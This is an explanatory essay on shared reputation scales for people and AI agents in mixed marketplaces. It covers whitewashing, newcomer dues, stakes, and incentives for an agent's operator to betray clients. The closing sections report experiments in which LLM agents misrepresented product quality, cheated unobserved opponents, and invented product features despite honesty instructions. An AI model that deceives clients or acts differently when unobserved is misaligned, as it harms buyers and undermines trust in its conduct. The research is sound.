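# Should AI agents and people share one reputation scale?

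## What would it mean to rate people and AI agents on one scale?

A reputation system collects reports of how members of a market or community have behaved and turns them into a score, such as a star average, a points total or a rank, that strangers can check before dealing with one another. Until recently, nearly everyone with such a score was a person or a firm. Some networks now also admit AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that act for someone over several steps, for instance by buying, selling or writing code. A mixed network is a market or community where people and AI agents deal with and rate one another. Its designers have to decide whether one kind of score can serve for both.

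Suppose a client on a job marketplace wants a sales spreadsheet cleaned up and a short report written from it, and gets two bids at about the same price. One is from a freelancer and the other is from an AI agent run by a small company. Both have a rating of 4.8 out of 5. The client will probably treat the bids as equally safe, but whether they are depends on what went into each rating.

Markets of this kind exist, though they are young. *Welcome to dealwork.ai*, a post by JETTO on that platform's own blog, describes AI agents and freelancers bidding for the same jobs "on equal footing", with payment locked until the client approves the work. On RentAHuman, which Y Combinator lists as founded in 2026, AI agents hire people, for example to collect data for robotics companies. On HackerOne, companies pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Prins reports in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months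 of Hackbot Activity* that an AI agent called XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's US leaderboard on the same reputation measure as its human competitors. Some registries are also built for agents, such as ERC-8004 on the Ethereum blockchain.

In August, the freelance marketplace Upwork (2026) announced a connection that lets clients' and freelancers' AI tools post jobs, draft proposals and submit finished work. The tools always act through the user's own authenticated account, so a freelancer's 4.8 rating may already partly reflect work done by software.

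### From a finished job to a choice of partner

In every reputation system, someone reports on a dealing, the network combines the reports and displays the result, and a stranger uses it to choose whom to deal with. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes a simple example in detail, the early eBay. After an auction, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. eBay counted the distinct users who had left a seller positive feedback, subtracted those who had left negative feedback, and showed the difference on each of the seller's listings. Buyers saw that number before they bid and could click through to the breakdown and the comments.

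Reputation scores lose information. Only about half of eBay's buyers left feedback, and sellers received a negative rating just 1% of the time. eBay also added together the ratings a member had earned as a buyer and as a seller, although paying promptly and describing goods honestly are different virtues. The display can also hide information. In a small follow-up experiment with 35 matched pairs of listings, one or two negative ratings on a new seller's profile made no measurable difference to what buyers would pay. Resnick and his co-authors suspect that most buyers looked at the net score and never clicked to see the details.

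A bare average has a further defect, which bears directly on the two bids. Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, argues that a reputation needs at least two numbers, a score and a measure of confidence that grows with evidence. In the formula he adopts, a participant with *r* units of positive and *s* units of negative evidence has an uncertainty of

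2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Suppose 4.8 out of 5 means that 96% of jobs were satisfactory. If the freelancer has done 50 jobs, 48 of them well, the uncertainty is 2/52, or about 0.038. If the agent has done 1,000 jobs, 960 of them well, it is 2/1,002, or about 0.002. Their scores are identical, but the freelancer's uncertainty is about nineteen times as large. By this measure the agent looks like the safer choice, provided that the software bidding for the next job is the same software that did the first.

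### Selection and discipline

A score can help the client in two ways. The first is selection, in which the score reveals quality the client can't inspect, so that good workers get chosen and bad ones don't. A history may reveal something about ability, as Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007) put it in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*. Among eBay sales on one day in 1999, 0.71% of those by sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and a clean record ended in neutral or negative feedback. The figure was 2.50% when the seller already had exactly one neutral or negative rating. Resnick and his co-authors found no such difference for sellers with 500 or more positive ratings, since none of the several hundred sales in either group ended in neutral or negative feedback.

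The other function is discipline, which makes misconduct costly. Suppose the freelancer could save $60 worth of time by handing over careless work and still collect a $100 fee. That pays only if the bad rating costs less than $60 in future earnings. Discipline therefore needs someone who will feel the loss and controls how the work gets done. The freelancer is that person, but for the AI agent it is at least partly the principal, meaning the person or organisation that answers for it.

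A reputation system can succeed at discipline without succeeding at selection, or the reverse, and field data can be used to distinguish the two. Until May 2008, eBay sellers could retaliate against a complaining buyer with a negative rating. In *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) studied what happened after eBay removed that option and buyers could report more frankly. Buyers' satisfaction rose significantly, but sellers did not leave the market any faster. If selection had caused the improvement, we would expect more of the bad sellers to have left. The improvement seems instead to have come from discipline, with the sellers who stayed behaving better. We can't assume that this balance carries over to AI agents in a mixed network, since a score might sort agents well and still give nobody a reason to run them carefully.

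Comparing well-rated with badly rated sellers can't show whether a score has economic value of its own, because the well-rated ones may also write better listings and stock better goods. Resnick and his co-authors avoided this problem by keeping the seller constant. One co-author, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He made up matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards and used a random device to choose which lot of each pair to list under his usual name and which under one of seven new identities created for the experiment. He gave the same service under every name, and he listed the two lots of a pair two weeks apart so that bidders would not see them side by side.

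Over twelve weeks this produced 198 usable pairs. Swanson sold 63% of the lots under his established identity and 56% under the new ones. Taking prices and failed sales together, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established identity, or about $1.23 on the median sale of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.044 on a one-sided test). Some of the premium may also come from buyers' private memory of Swanson rather than his public score, since people who had already rated him made up 24% of the bidding on his established listings and 11% on the others. Still, the same man selling the same sort of goods earned more under a name with a record, which gives sellers enough reason to build a record or fake one.

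### The four parts of a scale

Putting people and AI agents on "one scale" sounds like a single decision. It is really four, and a network can answer them differently.

The first is the unit, which is what the score measures. If the marketplace asks clients to rate their "overall experience", one client may take a star off the freelancer for slow replies, while another gives the agent full marks for finishing in ten minutes despite getting a column wrong. The two workers' stars then measure different things. If the marketplace asks whether the worker completed the job as agreed, and displays the share of yes answers, the unit is a probability that applies to whoever did the work. HackerOne has a measure of this kind called Signal, which tracks the accuracy of a researcher's reports. According to HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, the company kept Signal for everyone when it began to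 list individuals and AI-powered collectives separately.

Anyone defining a common unit also has to specify what sort of work it covers. In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) warn that a flat global score invites abuse across domains, where an agent earns trust on one kind of task and exploits it on another. A record of a thousand error-free spreadsheets is poor evidence that an agent can negotiate a lease. The same is true of people, but the problem comes up more often with an agent that will bid on any kind of work.

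The rating rules set who may rate, what proof of a transaction they must give, and how much each rating counts. eBay accepted ratings only from the two parties to a completed auction. The job marketplace could likewise require a paid job behind every rating, whether a person or an agent gives it, but count all of one principal's agents as a single rater. Even an identically worded rule can affect people and agents differently. Prost observes that people read English non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, so someone who reviews a 7,000-word paper five minutes after opening it can't have read it. Filtering out reviews that arrive too fast for a human to have read the paper makes sense for human raters, but it would discard careful reviews along with careless ones from AI agents, which can process the same text in seconds.

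The starting value is the trust a newcomer gets before having a record. eBay gave every newcomer a zero and, for the first thirty days, a sunglasses icon. A mixed network could likewise treat every newcomer the same, person or agent. Or it could start a freelancer with verified documents higher than an unknown agent, or require the agent's principal to put down a stake, a deposit the principal loses if the network finds that the agent cheated.

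Last, there is the threshold, the score at which a participant gains or loses access to something, such as the right to bid on large jobs. Here a little arithmetic shows why a shared unit need not bring a shared threshold with it. Suppose a client gains *G* from a job that succeeds and loses *L* from one that fails. Hiring is worthwhile when the probability of success is above

*L* / (*G* + *L*).

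If a successful job gains the client $100 and a failed one loses $400, the client should hire anyone whose score shows a chance of success above 80%. Suppose a failure by the agent costs $900 instead, perhaps because the freelancer would come back and repair the damage but nobody would do that for the agent. The agent then needs a score above 90%. Both scores are in the same unit, and the client has good reason to require a higher one from the agent only if the agent's failures cost more.

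The reverse arrangement, which applies one threshold to scores that measure different things, is harder to defend. For example, a rule that anyone rated above 4.5 may bid on large jobs holds two groups to different standards if one group's stars mostly reflect speed and the other's mostly reflect courtesy, even though the rule appears to treat them the same.

### What AI agents change

People were gaming reputation systems long before AI agents joined them. In whitewashing, someone drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities to gain influence, for example by rating itself. These systems also suffer from reputation inflation, in which ratings rise although raters are no more satisfied, so a 4.8 that once marked the best becomes average.

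The postcard experiment shows that the first two require little technology. One dealer ran eight identities for twelve weeks, and the researchers heard nothing to suggest that any bidder had noticed. For the follow-up, they planted the bad ratings by buying from their own new sellers through fictitious accounts. AI agents change the cost and speed through a few properties that people mostly lack.

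AI agents can act in parallel. Abdullahi (2025) reported in *AI Bug Hunter Sets Milestone By Claiming Top Spot on HackerOne's Leaderboard* that XBOW submitted more than 1,000 vulnerability reports in a few months. The software company Elastic, which receives such reports, saw a huge increase in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, and its analysts spend most of their time on submissions they close as merely informative or not applicable. High volume also makes a score lag behind conduct. If the agent in the example takes fifty jobs a day and clients need a week to leave a rating, it will have accepted 350 jobs before the first complaint about a new fault appears, while a freelancer who does two jobs a week will have accepted two.

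An operator can also replace an agent overnight. Zhang and colleagues point out that the classic reputation algorithms assume fairly stable identities and do not directly address replacing an agent's code. The company in the example could switch the agent to a cheaper AI model on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the profile would still show 4.8, even though the old model did the thousand jobs that made the score look so certain. Freelancers sometimes pass work to a subcontractor, which raises the same problem, but their own skill rarely changes from one day to the next.

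AI agents can also be copied. A company can run a hundred copies of its agent behind one profile, or open a second profile for an identical copy, which would start with no record despite being equally skilled. A fault in one copy is likely to be in all of them, so a hundred failures may have a single cause.

Finally, agents are quick and easy to create. Prost calls identities "essentially free" in an open network where an identity is just a cryptographic key. JETTO writes that a developer can connect an agent to dealwork.ai in minutes by pointing it at a single text file of instructions. A freelancer who ruins a 4.8 rating can open a new account too, but has only one working week to divide among all their accounts. The company behind an agent can have a new one bidding the same afternoon and keep the old one running until its score is too low to win work.

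## What happens when a bad record can be dropped for a new identity?

If a company can replace a badly rated agent in an afternoon, clients have reason to be wary of every new profile, including those of honest newcomers. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) used game theory to work out how much this wariness harms a community and whether a better system could avoid that harm. They wrote about people on the early internet, but their argument applies wherever anyone can freely take a new name.

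### A game with disposable names

In the model, members of a large community are paired at random in each of many periods, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, both earn nothing. A player earns 1 more by cheating than by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leave for reasons of their own, and the same number of new players arrive. A player therefore stays for 1/α periods on average, or ten periods if α is 0.1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. But a player can take a new name free of charge at the start of any period, and nobody can tell that player from a genuine newcomer.

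There is also a small probability that a player who means to cooperate cheats by mistake, much as a lost connection in an online backgammon game can look like poor sportsmanship. All the players are equally able, so the model covers discipline but not selection. Friedman and Resnick measure success by the average payoff per player per period, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always cheats.

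When names are fixed, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players cooperate with everyone, including newcomers, but cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous period. Someone who breaks the rule by cheating gains 1 in that period and loses 2 in the next if they are still playing. If α, the chance that a player leaves after each period, is 0.1, the expected loss is 90% of 2, or 1.8, which is more than the gain. Everyone therefore cooperates, apart from mistakes and the punishments that follow them.

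This rule fails when new names are free, because a cheater is punished only if they keep the old name. A player can cheat, take a new name, be welcomed as a newcomer and cheat again, gaining an extra 1 each time.

The community could instead punish everybody, with all players refusing to cooperate forever after a single act of cheating. Nobody would then want to cheat under any name, since the collapse would hurt the cheater too. In theory this restores full cooperation, but the first mistake would end it permanently. Shorter collective punishments also fail when the community is large. If 1,000 players each make a mistake 1% of the time, about ten will do so in each period, so there would almost always be a mistake to punish.

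### Newcomer dues

Making a new name worth less than an old one in good standing removes the advantage of cheating and then starting again. Newcomer dues do this by requiring newcomers to accept worse treatment. In the model, a public random signal picks out some periods in which veterans cheat the newcomers they meet, and the newcomers cooperate anyway. Players who have cheated, even by mistake, start again under a new name and face the same dues as any other newcomer.

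Outside the model, dues are usually subtler. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's check to clear but shipped to established buyers at once. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the one without a reputation had to send a card first. The lower prices the postcard dealer got under his new names are dues of the same kind.

The dues have to be just large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. With α = 0.1 again, very rare mistakes and a very large community, veterans in the model must cheat newcomers in about 58% of periods. A newcomer meets a veteran 90% of the time, so they have about a 53% chance of being cheated, and their expected payoff in the first period is about −0.05. A veteran expects about 1.06, slightly more than 1 because some of the players they meet are newcomers they can cheat. The difference is 1.11. Someone who cheats has a 90% chance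 of staying into the next period and losing that amount, so their expected loss is 1, which equals the gain from cheating.

The cost to the community follows from one more observation, which Friedman and Resnick (1999) use in the proofs of an earlier version of the paper. Every act of cheating lowers the total payoff by 1, whoever does it. When α is 0.1, about 5.3% of players cheat in an average period, all of them veterans collecting dues, so the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.947. In general it is

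1 − α/(2 − α).

| Share of players leaving each period (α) | Average stay, in periods | Periods in which veterans cheat newcomers | Average payoff with fixed names | Average payoff with free names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 54% | 1 | 0.974 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 58% | 1 | 0.947 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 69% | 1 | 0.889 |

Newcomers bear the loss when they join. Over a whole stay, the average player is only about half a unit worse off, because those who remain collect dues from others later. Someone who joins for a single period bears the full loss and recovers none of it. Faster turnover makes the whole community worse off because more of its members are new at any one time.

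### Why nothing else does much better

Friedman and Resnick proved that dues are close to the best any community can do when names are free. The proof applies when α is below 0.3 and the community is large enough that some mistakes happen in every period, even as the error rate shrinks towards zero. Under those conditions, no stable pattern of behavior yields an average payoff noticeably above 1 − α/(2 − α).

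Friedman and Resnick argue that veterans must, on average, do enough better than newcomers that nobody gains by cheating and coming back under another name. The aim is then to create that gap with as little cheating as possible. When a veteran cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so a single act widens the gap from both sides. When two newcomers cheat each other, each loses 1 and no veteran gains. They therefore conclude that slow starts, in which newcomers deal with each other for low stakes until they have a record, waste more than dues that go to veterans.

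To spare innocent newcomers, a community could charge them dues only after a period in which somebody cheated, since if nobody cheated, no cheater can be hiding among them. This would help in a small community. But with 1,000 players and a 1% error rate, the chance that a period passes without a slip is about 1 in 23,000, so newcomers would almost always owe dues. Adjusting dues to the amount of recent cheating fails for a similar reason, because in a large community one deliberate offense is hard to detect among the many accidental ones.

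The result depends on identical players and a perfect public record, and real networks have neither. I would not use the table to forecast anyone's losses, but the reasoning behind it doesn't require those exact numbers.

### When people and agents start together

Suppose a network gives verified freelancers and unverified AI agents the same starting value. The freelancers have shown documents, so the network would recognize them if they came back under another name, but the agents' operators could return unrecognized.

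Suppose that 80 freelancers and 20 agents join in a month, and that each newcomer must lose $300 in early earnings, through low prices and small jobs, to make dropping a bad record not worthwhile. If clients treat all newcomers alike, the month's newcomers lose $30,000, of which $24,000 comes from freelancers. The loss doesn't deter freelancers from anything, because a bad record would have followed them anyway. They bear it only because agents can easily get new identities.

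This example is only an illustration, since Friedman and Resnick's proof concerns a single population in which everyone can change names for free and nobody is verified. Clients would still be somewhat cautious about freelancers in a separate pool because they don't yet know how good those freelancers are. If profiles show who is verified, clients can also tell verified and unverified freelancers apart even when both start with the same score. The overcharge is most likely where software acts on the score alone, for example by ranking bids or barring freelancers with low scores from large jobs.

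The agents' dues may not need to be as high as free registration suggests. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) distinguishes what it takes to create an identity from what it takes to get back into business, which includes winning back clients and rebuilding a record. If clients already send little work to unknown agents, that slow rebuilding serves as dues. But when the network gives everyone the same generous starting value to spare the freelancers, it also makes rebuilding faster for an operator who has just discarded an agent's bad record.

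### Entry fees

A network could charge a fee for each new identity instead of having members mistreat newcomers. Anyone who cheats and returns under a new identity would have to pay again. If the network shares each period's fees among the existing members, and everyone uses the same number of identities, members can in principle expect to get back what they paid.

Friedman and Resnick find two faults with sharing out the fees. It gives people a reason to linger just to collect their share, and those who expect to leave soon won't recover what they paid. The network could keep the fees or give them to charity, but then differences in wealth become a problem. To show this, Friedman and Resnick imagine a case with α at 0.1 in which a unit of money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones.

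Friedman and Resnick leave the arithmetic to the reader. Cheating gains a player 1, and the cheater has a 90% chance of being around to pay the next fee. A fee of about 1.11 therefore deters the poor, but it takes about 111 to deter the rich. A poor player earns 10 over ten periods of full cooperation, so would not pay 111 to join. No fee can therefore deter the rich without shutting out the poor. Friedman and Resnick add that the same problem arises when players value money equally but have different amounts to gain from the game.

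That second version fits people and fleets of agents. The freelancer described earlier does two jobs a week and the agent does fifty a day, in a market where ratings take a week to arrive. If careless work saves the freelancer $60 a job, two careless jobs bring in $120 before the first complaint. If it saves the agent's operator only $5 a job in computing costs, 350 careless jobs bring in $1,750 over the same week. Leaving aside the value of the lost record, a $120 fee would deter the freelancer, but the operator would pay it and still come out $1,630 ahead with each discarded identity. A $1,750 fee would deter both, but the freelancer, at $100 a job, would need almost nine weeks to earn it back, while an honest operator would recover it far sooner.

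Charging by the job instead of by the identity reverses the problem. Deterring the freelancer takes a charge of $60 for each job a newcomer may take before ratings arrive. The same rate would cost the agent's operator $21,000, twelve times what is needed to deter the operator. Under these assumptions, a common fee schedule overcharges one group or fails to deter the other. A refundable stake would be easier on honest members, though someone would then have to judge who had cheated. Friedman and Resnick prefer pseudonyms that a person can obtain only once in each community.

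### People whitewash too

Many people also drop a bad record when they can.

Wibral (2014), in *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems*, tested this in a laboratory with student volunteers. In each of 20 rounds, a buyer could send a seller up to 10 units of money. The experimenter tripled the amount, the seller chose how much to return, and the buyer rated the seller. In one version sellers kept their ratings throughout, while in the other they could erase them before any round and appear as "new". Newcomers joined partway through both versions, so buyers in the second could not be sure whether a "new" seller had just joined or had erased earlier ratings.

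In a market with no AI agents, sellers who could erase their ratings did so in 28.4% of rounds, most often when they had one more bad rating than good. After the first round, only 10% of the sellers labeled "new" were actually new. Buyers earned an average return of 40% on these newcomers but lost 10% on sellers who had erased their records. Buyers became wary and sent "new" sellers an average of 4.88 units, compared with 7.38 when identities were fixed. Honest newcomers therefore received less because other sellers had erased their records.

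The dues were also too low to stop sellers from dropping bad records. Sellers with one more bad rating than good received only 3.29, so they gained by becoming "new" again. Where ratings were erasable, sellers who collected mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 a round, while those with mostly good ones earned 18.39. With fixed identities, the two groups' earnings did not differ significantly. Friedman and Resnick's players settle on dues that make whitewashing pointless, but Wibral's buyers kept trusting "new" sellers even though they lost money on them on average. A mixed network could easily have the same problem, with dues that burden honest people but still fail to stop cheaters.

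Whitewashing is unusually easy in laboratory experiments, where sellers can change names with a click, but businesses do it even when it takes some trouble. McDevitt (2011) found in *Names and Reputations* that a residential plumbing firm with a complaint record one standard deviation above the average was 133.2% more likely to change its name. Firms with longer track records were less likely to do so, as expected if an old name is worth keeping.

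US trucking firms with a poor safety history sometimes register again as new ones. They are known as "chameleon" carriers. GAO, the US government's audit office, counted 1,136 carriers with chameleon attributes in 2010, up from 759 in 2005, though some of them may not have been chameleons. Of the applicants with such attributes, 18% were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Having to register with the government did not stop chameleon carriers, partly because the regulator's vetting program left out freight carriers, which made up 98% of new applicants in 2010.

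Offenders still drop bad records by taking new identities. *Catching chameleons* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) describes two bills in the US Congress that take different approaches to detecting repeat offenders. One would let the transportation secretary immediately inactivate certain registration numbers, according to FleetOwner's *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules* (2026).

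The case for treating newcomers differently rests on how easily they can discard a name, and whether they are human is only a rough guide to that. A freelancer who signs up with only an email address poses much the same problem as an anonymous agent, although the agent can do more damage before anyone notices. If an agent's bad record stays with its verified principal, the agent has no more need to start at a disadvantage than a verified freelancer does. If a network does set separate starting values, it has better reason to separate verified members from unverified ones than people from agents.

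## When does the fear of losing a good score keep an AI agent honest?

In Friedman and Resnick's game, cheating gains a player the same amount regardless of their reputation. In real markets, clients trust well-rated workers with more money, so a better score lets its holder steal more. Gatta and colleagues built their model of AI-agent markets around this problem.

Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for small firms, which pay it in advance. In each period, the operator (whoever controls the agent) can do the work honestly and collect a fee, or betray the clients once, keep much of their money, and continue with a damaged reputation or a new identity. The amount that clients entrust to the agent depends on its score and how much evidence is behind it.

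| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the baseline model |
|---|---|---|
| *F* | Score, from 0 to 1 | varies |
| *M* | Depth of the record, from 0 to 1 | varies |
| *v*(*F*, *M*) | Volume of business the agent attracts | √(*F* × *M*) |
| *f* | Fee, as a share of that business | 0.06 |
| θ | Share of that business the operator can steal | 0.7 |
| β | Value today of a dollar due next period | 0.9 to 0.975 |
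| κᴿ | Cost of re-entering the market after a betrayal | 0.05 |
| κˢ | Stake, as a share of the business | varies |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from a real market. To put them in dollars, suppose a period is a week and a perfect score with a full record attracts $10,000 of business.

### Why a better score both deters and tempts

An agent with $10,000 of weekly business earns $600 a week in fees. If β is 0.9, next week's $600 is worth $540 today, the following week's is worth $486, and so on. The whole stream adds up to $600 / (1 − 0.9), or $6,000. Stealing 70% of one week's business brings in $7,000.

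Doubling the business doubles both sums. The operator then has twice as much to lose and twice as much to take, and the gap between them also doubles. Whether a better reputation makes betrayal more or less attractive therefore depends on which sum is larger per dollar of business. When reputations change very slowly and there is no stake, temptation grows with reputation if

θ > *f* / (1 − β).

With a fee of 0.06 and a β of 0.9, the cut-off on the right is 0.6. Since θ is 0.7, which is above the cut-off, a better reputation makes betrayal more tempting. If β is 0.95, the same stream of fees is worth $12,000 and the cut-off rises to 1.2. θ is then below the cut-off, so a better reputation makes the operator more reluctant to cheat.

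This rule shows only whether the temptation to betray clients rises or falls. Whether betrayal pays also depends on the cost of re-entering under a new identity. In the baseline model, re-entry costs $500, and a new identity attracts only $100 of business a week, which is worth about $54 to an honest operator when β is 0.9. At $10,000 of business a week, betrayal therefore yields $7,000 − $500 + $54, or $6,554, compared with $6,000 from honest work. At $3,000 a week, betrayal yields $1,654 and honest work $1,800. The operator stays honest while the agent is building its reputation and cheats once its weekly business passes about $4,460.

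Temptation can also fall as reputation grows, so that betrayal pays only for agents with little business. Suppose that β is 0.95 and re-entry is free. For an operator who robs clients of $70 every week, each time under a new name, the income from next week on is worth $1,330. With $2,000 of weekly business, betraying clients now and then switching to these weekly robberies is worth $2,730, compared with $2,400 for staying honest. With $10,000 of weekly business, betrayal is worth $8,330 and honesty $12,000.

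These calculations assume that reputations change very little. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically and found that the simple formula closely matched the boundary between honesty and betrayal when each period's result changed the score and the depth of the record very little. When new results carried a weight of 10% or 20%, the match was worse, and temptation could rise with reputation in some places and fall in others.

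Whether this fear keeps an agent honest depends heavily on β. Gatta and colleagues note that β is closer to 1 when clients arrive more often, so the fear should work better on a busy agent. But an operator who expects a rival's product to take the business within weeks should put little weight on future fees. People who plan to leave a market pose the same problem. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, cite a finding by Cabral and Hortaçsu that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose 44% before they left the site.

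### How much of the score survives a betrayal

Operators do not always have to start again after cheating. Suppose the purchasing agent's score and depth of record are both 0.81, so it attracts $8,100 of business a week. If the newest period counts for 10% of the score and the agent gets a zero for cheating, its score falls to 0.73. Its record keeps getting deeper, so weekly business falls only to about $7,700. If the network had forced the operator to start again under a new identity, weekly business would have fallen to $100.

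Gatta and colleagues proved that, for a given value of future business, letting an agent keep more of its reputation after a betrayal never makes betrayal less attractive. Their numerical results generally agree. Forcing a restart left fewer combinations of score and depth at which betrayal was profitable.

Forcing a cheater to restart under a new name deters cheating only if newcomers get little business. An operator who can choose whether to restart will keep the old name if a betrayal barely affects its score and drop it if the score collapses. A network therefore has to lower the old name's score sharply after serious misconduct and also make new names worth little. A simple average barely lowers the score after one betrayal. The spreadsheet agent with 960 good jobs out of 1,000 could steal from its next client and still show 95.9%.

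### Sanctions outside the score

People usually have more to lose than a score. A freelancer who cheats a client out of money may face a lawsuit or a criminal charge, and a marketplace that has checked their documents can keep them out. They may also lose their main source of income and the respect of people who know them. Lei and colleagues cite behavioral research in which people's honesty depended on how rules were framed and enforced, as well as on what they stood to gain.

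In the model, any such loss reduces the gain from betrayal, just as the cost of re-entry does. At $10,000 of weekly business and a β of 0.9, betrayal paid only $554 more than honesty. A 10% chance of a $6,000 court judgment, which costs $600 on average, would reverse the decision. A freelancer and an anonymous operator could have the same score, fees and chance to steal, but only the operator would find stealing worthwhile. A registered company that answers for its agent can be sued too, so the difference is again accountability rather than being human.

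### What a stake adds and what it costs

Where the law can't reach an operator, a network can require a refundable stake. Gatta and colleagues set the stake as a share of the business the agent handles. They also account for the cost of locking up the money, which is 3% of the stake per period in one of their examples.

With these figures and a β of 0.9, a stake of $1,000 on $10,000 of business is enough to keep the operator honest. It cuts the value of betrayal to about $5,550, while the cost of locking up the money cuts the value of honesty to $5,700. The smallest stake that works is about $790. If the operator cared nothing about future business, the network would need a stake of about $6,080. Reputation therefore provides most of the deterrence in this example, and the stake covers the shortfall. A network could also require a stake only for weekly business above $4,460.

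In the numerical results, larger stakes and a higher β generally narrowed the range of reputations at which betrayal was profitable. But stakes also make honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues show that when the stake rises, an operator who stays honest puts no more effort into quality, and may put in less, because extra business is worth less. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make betrayal more tempting for the operator of a busy agent. In the slow-moving version of the model, however, it never turns an operator who would have been honest into a cheat, provided the stake costs less than the fee. Gatta and colleagues advise using the smallest stake that prevents betrayal, and suggest paying interest on the money or accepting assets with few other uses.

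Requiring the same stake from people and agents is easier to justify than charging them the same fee. Suppose the earlier charge of $60 for each unrated job were refundable and money cost 5% a year. The agent's operator would pay about $20 a week to keep $21,000 locked up for 350 jobs, and the freelancer would pay about 12 cents a week to keep $120 locked up for two. The operator would still have to find the $21,000, but would lose it only by cheating.

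Someone also has to decide when a stake is forfeit. Lei and colleagues simulated a market of AI agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which sellers could back a claim about quality with a deposit. A buyer who doubted the claim could pay a fixed fee to challenge it, and received the deposit if the goods were worse than advertised. When ratings were the only check on sellers, they misrepresented quality. Deposits reduced the deception, including when the researchers sent sellers messages about financial pressure. Lei and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues with AI sellers and human buyers, in which deposits reduced cheating and raised honest sellers' profits. In Lei and colleagues' simulation, a challenge always revealed the true quality, but a client's complaint that a report is shallow would be much harder to judge.

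### Do language models respond to a reputation?

Gatta and colleagues assume that the decision-maker weighs today's gain against future income. Most AI agents run on large language models, and researchers have tested whether those models behave this way.

The early results were mixed. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had groups of 12 agents play a game in which a donor could give up some resources and the recipient got twice as much. No two agents met again, but each donor saw what the recipient had last given to someone else, and what earlier partners in that chain had given. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents wrote their own strategies after seeing the survivors'. Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous in three runs out of five. GPT-4o agents gave less over time, and Gemini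 1.5 Flash agents became only slightly more generous. Average donations started at 44% and 47% in the two failed Claude runs and at 50% or more in the successful ones, so small differences at the start may have decided the outcome.

Ren, Fu and colleagues reported a much larger effect in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025). Their system, RepuNet, let 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini rate one another, gossip, and choose whom to keep dealing with. In a prisoner's dilemma, 93% of choices were cooperative by the end with the full system, compared with 9% without it. Removing only the gossip left cooperation at 90%, but removing only the ratings cut it to 46%.

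These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from fear of a bad rating. Agents with good ratings found one another and cut off the rest, which is selection. The researchers had also told some of the agents to care about the common good. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, criticize that choice, and point out that Vallinder and Hughes used a game with a fixed end, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium for self-interested players. (Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents how many rounds there would be.)

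A better test is whether agents cooperate when reputation makes it worthwhile and stop when it doesn't. In the game that Zhu and colleagues used, helping costs *c*, being helped is worth *b*, and players alternate between the two roles. If everyone refuses to help those who have refused others, cooperation can last when

γ ≥ *c* / *b*,

where γ, like β, is the weight on the next period. If help costs $1 and is worth $5, a weight of 0.2 is enough. Zhu and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length followed these incentives more closely than ordinary chat models, which often helped even when it did not pay. With no way for news of their conduct to spread, GPT-4o mini agents still helped 36% of the time. That is pleasant for their partners, but it means that a good record may say little about what the agent would do for money.

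In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of being observed by telling small open models either that future opponents would see their choice or that it was anonymous. Making the choice public raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in reasoning models and 3.9 points in ordinary ones. When choices were private, the reasoning models sometimes cheated opponents with the highest score more often than opponents with scores just below it.

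Reputation helped a group of mostly newer models less. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. They measured average payoffs on a scale from 0%, where everybody cheats, to 100%, where everybody cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single encounter, no record | 7% |
| New partners, with their own past actions visible | 32% |
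| New partners, with their earlier partners' actions visible too | 23% |
| Repeated dealings with the same partner | 59% |
| Binding contracts with payments between players | 80% |

In theory, full cooperation was possible in every row except the first. The 80% chance of another round was more than enough to make a good reputation worth keeping. Yet in further tests of the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated less under reputation when future rounds were more likely. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with those who had no history. An agent gains little from a good record if other agents treat it worse than a newcomer.

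Part of the problem may be how models judge others. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) tested two models and found that both approved of nearly all cooperation and disapproved of nearly all cheating, whatever the other party's reputation. Under that rule, someone who refuses to deal with a known cheat also gets a bad mark, which discourages the refusals that make a bad reputation something to fear.

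These games leave out most of what happens in a shop. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had competing AI sellers write product listings. The sellers invented product features in 63% to 80% of listings, depending on the model, despite instructions to be honest.

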